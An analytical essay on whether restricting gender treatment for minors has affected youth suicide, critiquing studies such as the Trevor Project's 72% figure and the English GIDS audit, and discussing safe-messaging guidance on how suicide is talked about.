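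It is not comparably dangerous. Even at the Finnish rate, about one patient in 2,000 dies by suicide in a year. The exception doesn't fit young people in immediate danger either, because hormones act over months and a suicidal teenager needs help the same day. The death records therefore don't justify making an exception for the drugs on the grounds that they are life-saving, though the drugs may still be worth offering for other reasons.

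Two panels can read the same evidence correctly and still give different advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that both estimate a drug prevents suicidal thoughts in 5 of every 100 patients, but the true effect could be anywhere from 15 fewer patients with such thoughts to 10 more. Both also expect 4 in every 100 patients to regret a permanent change. The first panel counts a benefit only once someone has demonstrated it, so it weighs a known harm against an unproven gain and advises against the drug. Because many patients want the physical changes for their own sake, the second panel counts those changes as a benefit even if the drug has no effect on suicidal thoughts, and it leaves the choice to families.

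NHS England reasons roughly like the first panel and NHMRC like the second. HHS gives less weight to what patients want, and argues that clinicians should refuse treatments with disproportionate risks even when patients ask for them. By contrast, a later version of the South African *Rapid review of gender-affirming healthcare for children and adolescents* stresses that the drugs generally produce the intended physical effects and that side effects are mostly mild and manageable.

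Policymakers have used the McMaster researchers' ratings to justify bans. In August 2025, Gordon Guyatt, who helped to develop GRADE, and several colleagues on the team wrote in a statement that it was "unconscionable" to use the low certainty of the evidence as a reason to forbid doctors from providing the treatment, and that patients and doctors should decide together. SEGM, which had paid for the reviews, draws far more restrictive conclusions from the same ratings. Guyatt's position depends on respect for patients' choices, not on a belief that treatment prevents suicide, so a doctor who agrees with him can offer a family the drugs without warning that their child may die if they say no.

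## Whether restricting treatment has raised suicides

If treatment prevents suicides, restricting it should cause some. England and more than half of the American states have now restricted it, and campaigners in both countries have said that suicides or suicide attempts rose as a result. English records don't show the steep rise campaigners described, and the best-known American study is mostly about school sports laws. But the studies that found no rise couldn't have detected a small one, because so few young people were receiving the treatment.

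### The waiting-list claim in England

In *Bell v Tavistock* in December 2020, the High Court doubted that most under-16s could give valid consent to puberty blockers, and the NHS restricted the drugs. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in September 2021. In 2024 the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group challenging the ban on private prescriptions, claimed on X that suicides among current and recent patients of the English clinic, GIDS, had surged since the 2020 judgment. It said there had been one suicide on the clinic's waiting list in the three years before the judgment and 16 deaths in the three years after.

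The group said its figures came from two staff members, whom it called whistleblowers. According to Appleby, the government's adviser on suicide prevention, the group posted screenshots from board papers and other documents as evidence, some recording suicides and others recording deaths from unspecified causes or "safety incidents". The group was therefore comparing suicides in the first period with deaths from any cause in the second, which could suggest a rise in suicides when there was none.

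Appleby checked the claim against an audit by the NHS trust that ran the clinic. The audit covered current and former patients over six years, each running from April to March.

| Suicides among patients | Three years to March 2021 | Three years to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 and over | 2 | 4 |
| All ages | 5 | 7 |

He concluded that the data did not support the claim of a large rise, and he criticised how campaigners had publicised it. The patients who died had faced problems including mental illness, traumatic experiences, family disruption and time in care.

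### What 12 deaths can show

If the expected number of suicides was the same in both periods, each of the 12 deaths was equally likely to fall in either, like 12 tosses of a coin. Chance would then produce an exact 6–6 split 23% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 5 and 7 the other 77% of the time. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.77, so the data give no sign of a change.

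The same test would also miss most real changes. With 12 deaths, a split of 3 and 9 has a *p*-value of 0.15. The smallest imbalance that reaches the usual 0.05 threshold is 2 and 10, at 0.04. If the restriction had doubled the number of suicides, a split at least that uneven would appear only about 18% of the time. For under-18s, the group whose access to blockers was at issue, all six deaths would have had to fall after the judgment to reach the threshold.

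The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise to more than five times the earlier number. Appleby's figures are strong evidence against the most extreme version of the claim. If suicides among patients had risen sixteenfold, a split as even as 5–7 would occur about once in 2,500 times. The figures can't exclude a moderate rise or fall.

The number of suicides also depends on the number of patients. Referrals to GIDS were rising, and Appleby thinks suicides among its patients probably rose over a longer period for that reason. If there were 40% more patients in the second period and the suicide rate stayed the same, five deaths in the first period would correspond to seven in the second.

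Appleby acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The judgment came two-thirds of the way through an NHS year, so his "before" period includes almost four months after it. The audit also listed some deaths as "not confirmed as suicide", some of which were probably unnatural. He argues that counting them would not change his conclusion, since small numbers fluctuate, but he doesn't say how many there were.

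Campaigners can fairly object that their claim was about patients on the waiting list, while the figures Appleby published cover all patients. He had seen the audit, which showed that patients had died at different points, including while waiting, during inpatient care and after discharge. He says the figures don't support the count of one death before and 16 after. But he withheld the detailed breakdown to avoid identifying anyone, so outsiders can't check what he says about the waiting list. The published totals do rule out 16 confirmed suicides on the list, because the audit found only seven among all patients in those three years.

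A separate national database of child deaths did show an increase in references to distress about gender identity in suspected suicides of under-18s in recent years, with a peak in 2021–22. Appleby thinks this was unlikely to be related to blockers. He suggests that more young people were expressing distress in terms of gender and that professionals were noticing it more often. Suicides among all under-18s were also higher that year, during the pandemic. Appleby wanted the figures explored further. Nobody had linked the database to the clinic's records, so it wasn't known whether these young people had ever sought treatment.

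None of this shows whether the ban on private supply that the Good Law Project was fighting raised suicides. The audit ended in March 2024, before that ban began.

### How researchers test the effect of a law

American researchers have more places to compare, because some states passed restrictions while others did not. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

*Estimated effect* = (change in states with a new law) − (change in states without one)

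Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 transgender teenagers in the first group of states report a suicide attempt before a law passes and 26 do afterwards. In the other states, the number rises from 15 to 18. The rise is six in the first group and three in the second, so the law's estimated effect is three more teenagers in every 100 reporting an attempt.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison works only if both would have risen by three without the law. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can confirm it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If something else, such as a worse epidemic, had been pushing the rate up faster in the states that passed laws, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the extra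 increase to the law.

### The 72% figure

*State-level anti-transgender laws increase past-year suicide attempts* (Lee, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to five surveys of transgender and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24, carried out between 2018 and 2022. It reported that the laws had increased suicide attempts by 7% to 72%. Lee, Hobbs and their colleagues all worked or had worked for the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity that campaigns against such laws and cites its own research in court. The charity announced the result under the title *Anti-Transgender Laws Cause up to 72% Increase in Suicide Attempts* (2024).

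There were good reasons to take the study seriously: its surveys had 61,240 transgender and nonbinary respondents, a leading journal had reviewed it, and suicide attempts had shown little sign of rising in the affected states before the laws passed. The psychiatrist Jack Turban argued in *Restrictive State Laws Tied to Higher Suicide Risk for Trans Youth* that evidence of causation would make it very hard for states to justify their bans before the Supreme Court.

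The estimate came from asking respondents how many times they had attempted suicide in the past year. Among those aged 13 to 17, the model estimated that the average was 0.39 attempts higher in the second period after a law passed than it would have been without the law. Dividing 0.39 by 0.54, the average across all states and years, gives 72%.

The three estimates of how much suicide attempts rose among these teenagers ranged from 7% to 72%. Time wrote that attempts "increased from 7% to 72%", which is easy to misread as meaning that almost three-quarters of the teenagers had attempted suicide. The estimates are also based on the number of attempts rather than the number of people, so a teenager who reported four attempts added as much to the total as four teenagers who reported one each.

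The 72% figure also uses the wrong divisor. The increase should be divided by the number expected in the affected states without the law, which the paper did not report. The increase would be 50% if that number were 0.78 and 130% if it were 0.30, so 72% could be too high or too low.

### Idaho and the blocked laws

In May 2026, Cohn and colleagues published a critique in the same journal, Nature Human Behaviour, that identified a more serious problem. SEGM's *Reassessing the Trevor Project’s Suicide-Attempt Findings* (2026) describes the critique and the reply from Lee's team. SEGM is critical of youth transition and Cohn is affiliated with it, so its account is not neutral. Another of the critics, Kathleen Kerr, directs biostatistics work at the University of Washington. She told The College Fix, a conservative-leaning student news site, that the critique "does not analyze policy or make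 any policy recommendations".

The critics asked Lee's team which states had supplied the data for each estimate. The analysis included 15 states that had passed laws, but most had passed them too late for the surveys to cover much of the period afterward.

| States | First period after the law | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Data | Data | Data |
| Arkansas, Mississippi, Montana, Texas, West Virginia | Data | None | None |
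| Nine other states | None | None | None |
| Estimated increase in attempts, ages 13 to 17 | 7% | 72% | 52% |

The two large increases therefore came from Idaho alone, where about 60 teenagers responded in each period. An extra 0.39 attempts per person is about 23 extra attempts among 60 people. Six respondents who each reported four more attempts than expected would be enough to produce that increase.

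Lee and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.42 for the increase, which is far too precise for so few people. If the number of attempts varied between teenagers with a standard deviation of 1 (an assumed figure), a 95% interval for the average of 60 of them would extend about 0.25 in either direction, about seven times as far as the reported one. Standard methods often understate the uncertainty when all the data from after a law come from a single state, and that may have happened here.

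Idaho also had no such law in force when the 72% increase appeared in the 2021 survey. It had passed two in 2020, one on school sports and one on birth certificates, but courts had blocked both by that autumn.

In their reply, Lee's team acknowledged Idaho's "prominent role" but said the criticisms "do not alter the interpretation of our findings". They argued that some school districts and sports associations had applied the sports law despite court rulings against it, and that public debate about the laws had continued. SEGM responds that such limited and uneven enforcement was unlikely to cause so large a rise. It also considers the continuing debate a weak explanation, because Lee's team had found no effect from public debate before the laws passed.

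The reply is more reasonable on the second point than SEGM acknowledges. A teenager might ignore a bill that may never pass and still be hurt when the state legislature votes for it, even if a judge later blocks it. But this explanation makes the result less relevant to the claim about withholding treatment. Neither Idaho law restricted blockers or hormones, so nobody in Idaho lost treatment because of these laws, and what happened to those 60 teenagers can't show what happens when doctors withhold it.

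### Other weaknesses in the study

The same is true of most of the laws in the study. Lee and colleagues treated 48 laws as a single kind of event. Thirty concerned competitive sport, and only seven concerned medical transition, one of which only called for a study. Four covered identity documents, three school activities, three bathrooms and one religious exemptions. Data collection ended in December 2022, before most of today's treatment bans existed. Even a flawless version of this study would have provided little evidence about those bans.

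The critics also questioned whether Idaho would have followed the same path as the comparison states, which included all of the Northeast and the West Coast. Lee's team replied that tests on earlier years had found no sign of diverging trends, and that dropping the largest comparison states made no difference. But less than 4% of the data for those tests came from Idaho. The state had only one survey from before its laws, and measuring a trend requires at least two.

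As a check, Lee's team chose two outcomes that the laws shouldn't affect, homelessness and full-time employment, to see whether the method would find an effect that wasn't there. It found an effect on both. The team replied that a few chance findings are normal in large datasets. That explanation is less convincing because both findings came from the same period, and the same small sample, as the headline 72% figure.

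Cohn and colleagues suggested the pandemic as another explanation, noting that Idaho began rationing hospital care in autumn 2021. This is the weakest part of their critique, because the survey asked about attempts over the previous 12 months, and most of those months came before the rationing started. Lee's team had also adjusted for each state's COVID-19 deaths, though that is a crude measure of how the pandemic affected teenagers.

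The 7% estimate didn't depend on Idaho alone, but it has a different problem. Its *p*-value was 0.049, just inside the usual limit of 0.05, and it was one of at least 30 tests. If no law had any effect, 30 independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 79% of the time. A common correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002. Lee's team answered that they had followed the journal's normal threshold. The correction is somewhat too strict for tests that overlap as much as these did, but a result of 0.049 would fail almost any version of it. (The 72% estimate would pass, since its reported *p*-value was below 0.001. Its weakness is where the data came from.)

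Most of the other tests found no effect. A second type of model, which estimated one average effect across all the time after a law passed, found no effect on any outcome. This is weaker evidence than SEGM suggests, because such models can mislead when states pass laws in different years. For serious thoughts of suicide, the third-period result suggested that the laws had reduced them. Few people would believe that, and the 72% figure depends on the same handful of Idaho respondents.

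SEGM wants the journal to publish a formal correction. Many people still know the study only by its headline. Ronita Nath, its senior author, told CNN that it was "the first time any study has shown this causal relationship", according to City Journal, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute. The Trevor Project has used the 72% figure in two Supreme Court cases, both about school sports. People have also used it in arguments about treatment bans, where it doesn't apply.

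### The Do No Harm study and dilution

In September 2026 Jay Greene and Ian Kingsbury of Do No Harm, which campaigns against these treatments for minors, produced a study using CDC data on suicide deaths among people aged 13 to 19 in 23 states with bans. They analysed the data in three ways and each time found that the bans had no effect on state suicide rates. The conservative site Townhall reported the finding in *New Study Shows Bans on 'Gender-Affirming Care' Did Not Increase Teen Suicide* (Curtis, 2026). AMAC, a conservative association for older Americans, made a stronger claim in its title, *Independent Report Demolishes Transgender Suicide Claim*, although the article itself describes Do No Harm as an advocacy group.

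The study improves on Lee's by examining treatment bans and by counting deaths instead of volunteers' answers. But it measures suicide among all teenagers, almost none of whom would have had treatment. Do No Harm itself counted fewer than 14,000 treated minors nationwide over five years, and roughly half of transgender teenagers live in states with bans.

Suppose, then, that 5,000 minors in those states would be treated each year if treatment were legal, and that the states have 10 million people aged 13 to 19, of whom 1,000 die by suicide each year. These are round numbers, but the right order of magnitude. At the Finnish clinic patients' rate of 51 per 100,000, between two and three of the 5,000 would die by suicide in a year. The last row of the table covers every transgender teenager in the states with bans, about 350,000 people, and assumes a rate of 20 per 100,000.

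| Suppose the bans had this effect | Additional deaths a year | Rise in the teenage total |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide rate doubles among the 5,000 | About 3 | 0.3% |
| Suicide rate rises tenfold among the 5,000 | About 23 | 2.3% |
| 2% of the 5,000 die by suicide each year | About 97 | 9.7% |
| Suicide rate rises by 72% among all 350,000 | About 50 | 5% |

A yearly total of 1,000 deaths would commonly vary by about 60 in either direction by chance alone. If the risk doubled for the young people who lost treatment, the increase would be too small to detect against that variation. More years of data would help, but not enough. Over five years there would be 5,000 deaths, give or take about 140, and the doubling would account for 13 of them.

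Greene and Kingsbury's result counts against the most alarming predictions. If even one in 50 of the young people denied treatment had died by suicide each year, a study like theirs should have detected it. The result is also weak evidence against a broader effect, since a 72% rise in deaths among all transgender teenagers might just be detectable over several years.

Other factors also dilute any effect. The study includes 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the bans generally don't cover, and suicide is more common at those ages than at 13 or 14. Some patients travel to other states for treatment. Some bans aren't in force. The Movement Advancement Project, a research group that supports LGBTQ rights, lists Montana's as permanently blocked, after an earlier block in 2023, and Kansas's as temporarily blocked since May 2026. Counting such states as having a ban repeats the mistake Lee's team made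 with Idaho, though here it would hide an effect rather than misattribute one.

The numbers are smaller still for blockers alone. Davis Vanguard's *Peer-Reviewed Study Finds Puberty Blockers Associated with Improved Mental Health Outcomes* (2026) gives an estimate from American insurance claims that between one and four of every 100,000 patients were transgender young people on blockers. Among 10 million teenagers, that would be 100 to 400 people. At the Finnish rate, one suicide would be expected among them every five to 20 years.

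Dilution is also a problem for an earlier claim by Greene. Greene (2022), in *Puberty Blockers, Cross-Sex Hormones, and Youth Suicide*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that suicide rates among young people were probably higher in states that made it easier for minors to get these drugs without parental consent. If so few teenagers take the drugs that a ban has no visible effect on a state's suicide rate, easier access is unlikely to have a visible effect either. And if easier access did raise suicide rates enough to show up in state totals, bans should have lowered them, but Greene's newer study found no change.

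### Evidence from the families affected

Researchers can avoid dilution by studying the young people who lost treatment. Human Rights Watch (2025), which wants the bans repealed, documented the experiences of young people and families affected by them, including increased anxiety and depression and seven reported suicide attempts. Such accounts can show how a ban might do harm, for example by interrupting treatment that a patient felt was working or by making a young person feel rejected. But the report has no comparison group, so it can't establish how many of the attempts would have happened anyway.

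A better study would start with patients who were already at gender clinics when the bans passed. Researchers could compare patients in states with bans to similar patients elsewhere, record who kept getting the drugs, and count suicide attempts using both hospital records and questionnaires. Suppose 10% of patients attempt suicide in an ordinary year and a ban raises that to 15%. A study with about 700 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and several large clinics working together could recruit that many.

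## What safe-messaging guidance asks and why

The way people talk about suicide can affect someone who is already thinking about it, even when what they say is accurate. Suicide-prevention bodies therefore publish safe-messaging guidance. They want people to discuss suicide without describing methods, blaming a single cause or presenting suicide as a normal response to hardship. They also ask for stories of people who recovered. There is good evidence for the rule on methods, but weaker evidence for the rule on single causes, which matters most for the suicide argument.

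### Who wrote the guidance, and for whom

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero dies by suicide. Some readers reportedly imitated the hero's suicide, and several European countries banned the book. Researchers call a rise in suicides after publicity about a suicide the Werther effect, or suicide contagion.

The sociologist David Phillips published the first systematic test in 1974. According to WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023), he identified 33 months in which an American newspaper ran a front-page suicide story, and found that suicides rose in 26 of them. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, chance would produce 26 or more rises about once in 1,500 times.

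Austrian experts wrote guidelines for journalists in 1987, after sensational coverage of suicides at one kind of public place in Vienna. Suicides at those places then fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. Other changes may have contributed, but the result encouraged other countries to write guidelines.

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance in 2000 and has updated it three times. The guidance is mainly for reporters, editors and photographers, but it also addresses anyone who speaks publicly about suicide, including on social media. An annex directs readers to separate advice for bloggers and to #chatsafe, Australian guidelines that help young people discuss suicide safely with each other online. In the UK, the current advice for journalists is Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026). The charity's *Suicide prevention communications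 guide* (2025) advises campaigners.

The guidance on LGBT people grew out of news coverage in September 2010, when American media reported the suicides of four gay young people and attributed each death to bullying. Haas (2017), in *What We Know Now*, recalls that much of the coverage made suicide seem an almost inevitable response to rejection. Movement Advancement Project then produced *Talking About Suicide & LGBT Populations* (2011) with the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP) and the Johnson Family Foundation, and Haas helped to develop it. The guide was for organisations and individuals as well as journalists, and had a section on social media. It warns, for example, that a Facebook post saying bullying is killing LGBT teenagers could make suicide look like a natural response to bullying.

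The same three bodies produced the second edition, Movement Advancement Project's *Talking About Suicide & LGBT Populations* (2017). Their partners included GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Transgender Law Center and the Trevor Project. These organisations support LGBT rights, so it would be unfair to dismiss their advice as an attempt by opponents to silence advocates.

### What the rules cover

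| Subject | Samaritans | WHO | Movement Advancement Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Don't speculate about a "trigger" | Don't reduce a suicide to a single factor | Don't attribute a death to one factor, such as bullying |
| Hardship | Don't present suicide as an understandable response to adversity | Don't make suicide seem a common reaction or a solution | Don't suggest that suicide is a natural reaction to discrimination |
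| Numbers | Avoid "epidemic", and take care when quoting statistics to young people | Avoid "epidemic", and explain what rates mean | Avoid "epidemic", and don't quote suicide rates for LGBT people |
| Hope | Explain that suicide is preventable and where to find help | Report how people coped with suicidal thoughts | Emphasise resilience, family acceptance and support |

The three bodies differ slightly on whether suicide can have a single cause. WHO says it never does, while the LGBT guide says suicide "almost always" has more than one cause and Samaritans says this is true "most of the time". The more cautious wording is easier to defend, since nobody can establish every cause of every death.

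A cause can matter even when there are others. Gritting an icy road might have prevented a crash, even if worn tyres and speeding also contributed. Similarly, a campaigner can say that something raises the risk of suicide without claiming that it explains a death. Samaritans advises campaigners who focus on one issue to present it as a risk factor, describe the wider context and maintain hope for the people affected. It adds that belonging to a particular group doesn't automatically mean a person is at high risk.

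The LGBT guide's rule on suicide rates is partly out of date. The guide said nobody knew the rates because death records don't include sexual orientation or gender identity, but researchers in Denmark and Finland have since calculated some by linking national registers. The guide also warned that counting deaths that happen close to an external event can encourage vulnerable people to see themselves as part of a larger story, and that concern still applies. Samaritans recommends looking at three or more years of data before identifying a trend, which is sensible when a clinic has only a few deaths a year.

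Families can still talk about suicide, and a worried parent can ask a child directly about suicidal thoughts. According to WHO, talking openly about suicide doesn't lead someone to take their life, and it can give them time to reconsider. The rules on publicity exist because an article or post may reach thousands of people whom its author can't see or help.

WHO also advises writers to start with the facts and avoid lists of myths, because audiences tend to remember the myths.

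### The advice about laws

In 2011 the LGBT guide advised people not to claim that a policy, or the lack of one, would by itself prevent suicide. It suggested talking about how anti-LGBT laws affect people's well-being. The 2017 edition addressed the opposite claim, telling readers not to "say that a specific anti-LGBT law or policy will 'cause' suicide". It explained that linking suicide directly to such laws can make suicide seem a natural reaction to them, and can lead people at risk to identify with those who have died.

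One reason Haas gives for keeping much of the earlier advice is new threats to LGBT people's well-being, such as bans on transgender people using certain bathrooms. Most of the bans on medical treatment came later, so the authors probably didn't have them in mind, and people dispute how the advice applies to those bans.

The same guide's list of factors associated with suicidal behaviour includes laws that encourage stigma. The guide also suggests that access to LGBT-affirming physical and mental health care can be protective, though it cites no study of blockers or hormones. Listing these factors is consistent with the rule, because an association with higher risk across a population doesn't show that a particular law will cause deaths. A campaigner who follows the guide can warn that a law may harm young people's mental health and explain where they can get help, but saying that children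 will die if the law passes would break the rule.

No author of the guide appears to have revised this advice. Movement Advancement Project still offered the August 2017 edition on its website in July 2026. AFSP was recommending it to journalists and LGBT organisations in December 2025, and another AFSP page was directing readers to it in May 2026. When AFSP published its concerns about laws affecting transgender people, it quoted an advocate who warned of "an increased risk for deterioration in mental health", wording that is compatible with the guide.

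### How a story can affect someone at risk

The main explanation for contagion is identification, seeing oneself in the person who died. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, distinguish two forms. In vertical identification, someone admires the person, as a fan admires a singer. In horizontal identification, they feel similar to the person, perhaps because they are the same age or have had the same experiences. Imitation can happen without either, but both probably make it more likely.

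Evidence from South Korea supports this explanation. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, compared daily suicide counts with the dates of prominent reports of these deaths from 2005 to 2018. Suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of a report. Women and younger people were more affected, and people reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own gender.

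Naming a single cause could make horizontal identification easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who died had five serious problems, each of which affects one in five teenagers independently of the others. Only about one teenager in 3,000 would have all five. If a report mentioned only one of them, such as bullying, one teenager in five could recognise their own situation in it. Real problems tend to occur together, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a single-cause explanation would still fit more readers than a full one.

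A second mechanism is normalisation. Someone with suicidal thoughts may be unsure whether to resist them or tell anyone. If people around them describe suicide as what anyone would do after rejection, acting on those thoughts may seem more acceptable and asking for help may seem pointless. Alarming statistics may have a similar effect by making suicide seem typical of a group. The claim that anyone would respond to rejection this way is also false. Movement Advancement Project points out that the large majority of LGBT people who face discrimination, bullying or family rejection don't become suicidal.

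Safe-messaging guidance advises against describing suicide methods because the details can make a method come to mind more readily for a vulnerable person, according to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, a study of deaths before and after a celebrity's suicide. A report that includes these details can therefore be dangerous even to a reader who has nothing in common with the person who died.

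Identification can also protect people. In Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost the woman he loves, but changes his mind after others remind him he has alternatives. The "Papageno effect" is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories about people who got through a crisis. Such a story can show a reader how someone in a similar position asked for help and what happened next. WHO recommends including several people with different backgrounds, and not making any of them seem heroic, because a reader in crisis may feel unable to match a hero.

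### How strong the evidence is

The strongest evidence of harm comes from coverage of celebrity suicides. A meta-analysis of separate studies found that suicides rose by 13% in the one to two months after a celebrity's suicide was extensively covered. When reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. This second result is particularly persuasive because a recession or a hard winter would be unlikely to increase deaths by the specific method in the news. WHO adds that suicides don't fall correspondingly afterwards, so the additional deaths are not simply ones that would have happened a little later.

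The added risk to any one person is tiny, but it matters across a country. More than 6,000 people a year die by suicide in the UK and Ireland, or about 1,000 every two months. A 13% rise over two months would mean about 130 more deaths, roughly two per million people.

The 13% may be too high for a typical celebrity death. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers have tended to study only cases that seemed to have a large impact. One Japanese study avoided much of this problem by including 109 celebrity deaths over two decades. It found an immediate rise of 4.7%, according to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021). An earlier review, *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), found that most studies supported a link between media coverage and suicidality, but warned of reporting bias.

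Researchers have less evidence about ordinary news stories. Hawley and colleagues studied 6,367 articles available in Toronto from 2011 to 2014 and compared the number of suicides in the week before each article with the number in the four weeks after it.

| Type of article | Number | Suicides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide, or another person's with the method | 2,882 | Rose or levelled off |
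| Coping or help, with no suicide or attempt | 355 | Fell |
| Everything else | 3,130 | Changed little |

The results fit the theory but are less precise than you would expect from the number of articles, because four years contain only about 208 weeks and articles published in the same week share the same suicide counts. The researchers also did not randomly assign articles to weeks, so other events may have affected both the news and the deaths.

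Researchers have run randomised trials of recovery stories. WHO counts eight that found protective effects, including one of videos for LGBTQ young people. A meta-analysis found that these stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. The trials are better evidence of cause and effect than the celebrity studies, but they measured thoughts and attitudes, not deaths.

The evidence on deaths comes from observational studies. One examined an American hip-hop song about getting help, whose title was a crisis line's phone number. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%).

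Whether publishing guidelines prevents suicides is a separate question. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. Most compared how many news items followed each rule before and after guidelines came out. A ratio above 1 means more items followed the rule afterwards.

| Rule | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
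|---|---|---|
| Don't describe the method | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Don't reduce a suicide to one factor | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Don't sensationalise or normalise suicide | 1.12 | 0.98 to 1.29 |
| Report how people cope and seek help | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |

If half of reports followed the single-cause rule before, a ratio of 1.16 would raise that share to 58%. This modest gain is uncertain, because a statistical test suggested that small studies with disappointing results may be missing. Deciding whether an article "oversimplifies" a death also takes more judgement than checking whether it describes a method.

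Only three of the studies measured suicides. Their combined result was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, so guidelines may save lives, but nobody has shown that they do. Two of the review's authors have led editions of WHO's guidance, and several worked on the studies they reviewed. That overlap is a reason for outside researchers to check the work, though the authors reported the uncertain result openly.

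The rule against blaming a suicide on a single cause has less direct evidence behind it than the rule against describing methods. Researchers have repeatedly found more suicides by a particular method after reports described it, but none of these studies isolates the effect of blaming a death on one cause. The single-cause rule relies on evidence that people respond more to the deaths of those who resemble them, and on the reasonable assumption that sharing a hardship with the person who died has a similar effect. The closest direct evidence is an earlier analysis of the Toronto articles, which found more suicides after reports that described suicide as inevitable.

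Accuracy also justifies the single-cause rule, independently of contagion. A report that attributes a suicide to one factor will usually be wrong, and it may draw attention away from depression or other treatable problems.

Almost all this research concerns accounts of people who have died or recovered. A warning that a future law or a refusal of treatment will lead to suicides usually names nobody and describes no method, so the 13% and 30% figures don't measure the harm it does. The concern about normalisation still applies, because a young person who hears the warning may conclude that people expect suicide of someone in their position.

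## Where the suicide argument and the guidance conflict

A campaigner who follows safe-messaging guidance can warn that a ban on treatment may harm young people's mental health, but can't say that children will die because of it. Both sides in Britain have blurred this distinction. Some campaigners have predicted deaths, and some of their opponents have claimed that the guidance rules out any link between treatment and suicide.

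### Appleby's criticism of the campaign

Louis Appleby made the best-known version of the charge in July 2024, when he reviewed the Good Law Project's claim that suicides among the English clinic's patients had surged. He found that the figures didn't support the claim, and he called the discussion on social media "insensitive, distressing and dangerous". People had reposted the claims thousands of times, and some leading journalists had repeated them and adopted the language of "dying children".

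Gript, a conservative Irish news site, quotes Jolyon Maugham, director of the Good Law Project, as saying that a ban on puberty blockers would "kill trans children". It also quotes Susie Green, a former head of the trans charity Mermaids, as saying that Wes Streeting, as Health Secretary, had blood on his hands.

A sentence like Maugham's gives a single cause and leaves out depression, trauma and family conflict, although the patients who died had faced several such problems. The Good Law Project has since acknowledged, in *New data shows surge in trans kids’ suicides following healthcare rollbacks* (2026), that there is often no single reason for a suicide, but the article's title still implies one.

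The sentence also presents death as the expected outcome, so young people who can't get treatment may take it as a prediction about themselves, which would be wrong for nearly all of them. Appleby worried that young people and their families would be "terrified by predictions of suicide as inevitable without puberty blockers". He said some replies on social media showed this was already happening.

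Young people who want puberty blockers are among those most likely to follow news about them. Appleby feared that distressed teenagers would identify with those who had died and imitate them. He also objected on behalf of the families of the about 200 teenagers who die by suicide in England each year. He thought nobody should use such deaths as a slogan or to win an argument.

*Trans+ suicides in the UK* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024) quotes Cleo Madeleine of Gendered Intelligence, a trans-led charity that supports young people. She said some of the language linking the ban to suicide could contribute to "a toxic environment" when young people were highly unlikely to get the drugs. A teenager who believes only blockers can help, but can't get them, may see no point in trying anything else. Appleby similarly regretted that blockers had become the test of whether a service accepts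 its patients.

The charge is a strong criticism of the wording, but the danger is harder to prove because most contagion studies concern reports of actual deaths. Appleby pointed to frightened replies online but had no data showing that self-harm rose after the posts. The danger is a reasonable inference from research on identification, so critics should describe it as a risk. Singal, who also accuses activists and journalists of breaking the guidance, recognises that he would make the same mistake if he announced that their stories will cause children to die.

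### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners reply that the risk is real and that people need to hear about it. Samaritans agrees that some groups are at higher risk and thinks that saying so can direct help to people who might otherwise be overlooked. The charity says its guidelines are meant to support safe discussion of suicide, "not to shut down conversations about it". It warns that preventing discussion can increase stigma and make it harder for people to ask for help.

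Samaritans says speakers should avoid suggesting that suicide is inevitable for members of a group, or that their identity is the only risk factor. It explains that many LGBTQ+ people face discrimination and barriers to getting help, which can raise their risk. A true statement about group risk therefore doesn't breach the guidance if the speaker explains it in this way.

Appleby himself linked services to suicide risk. He thought there were good reasons to believe that the risk was high among young people with gender dysphoria, and that their distress would probably grow if services seemed to reject them. If the guidance prohibited every such link, his own report would have violated it.

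Silence can also hide harm. In February 2026 the Good Law Project published figures that it had obtained from the National Child Mortality Database through a freedom of information request. They showed five suicides of "trans children" in England in 2019–20, four in 2020–21, 22 in 2021–22 and 10 in 2022–23. Appleby had disclosed that references to gender distress peaked in 2021–22, but he hadn't said how many deaths were involved. He cited a convention against publishing counts below three, which wouldn't have prevented him from giving a number as large as 22. (The number available to him may have been lower, because reviews of child deaths can take years.)

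The Good Law Project had a fair complaint about disclosure, but it concluded more than the figures could support. As Appleby had noted, the database didn't show whether these children had sought treatment. In *Britain’s Good Law Project Again Claims the NHS Caused a Surge*, Ryan objects that such data can't connect the deaths to NHS policy. The number of deaths also fell in 2022–23, although the Good Law Project says the NHS never lifted the restrictions. Unfinished reviews might explain part of that fall.

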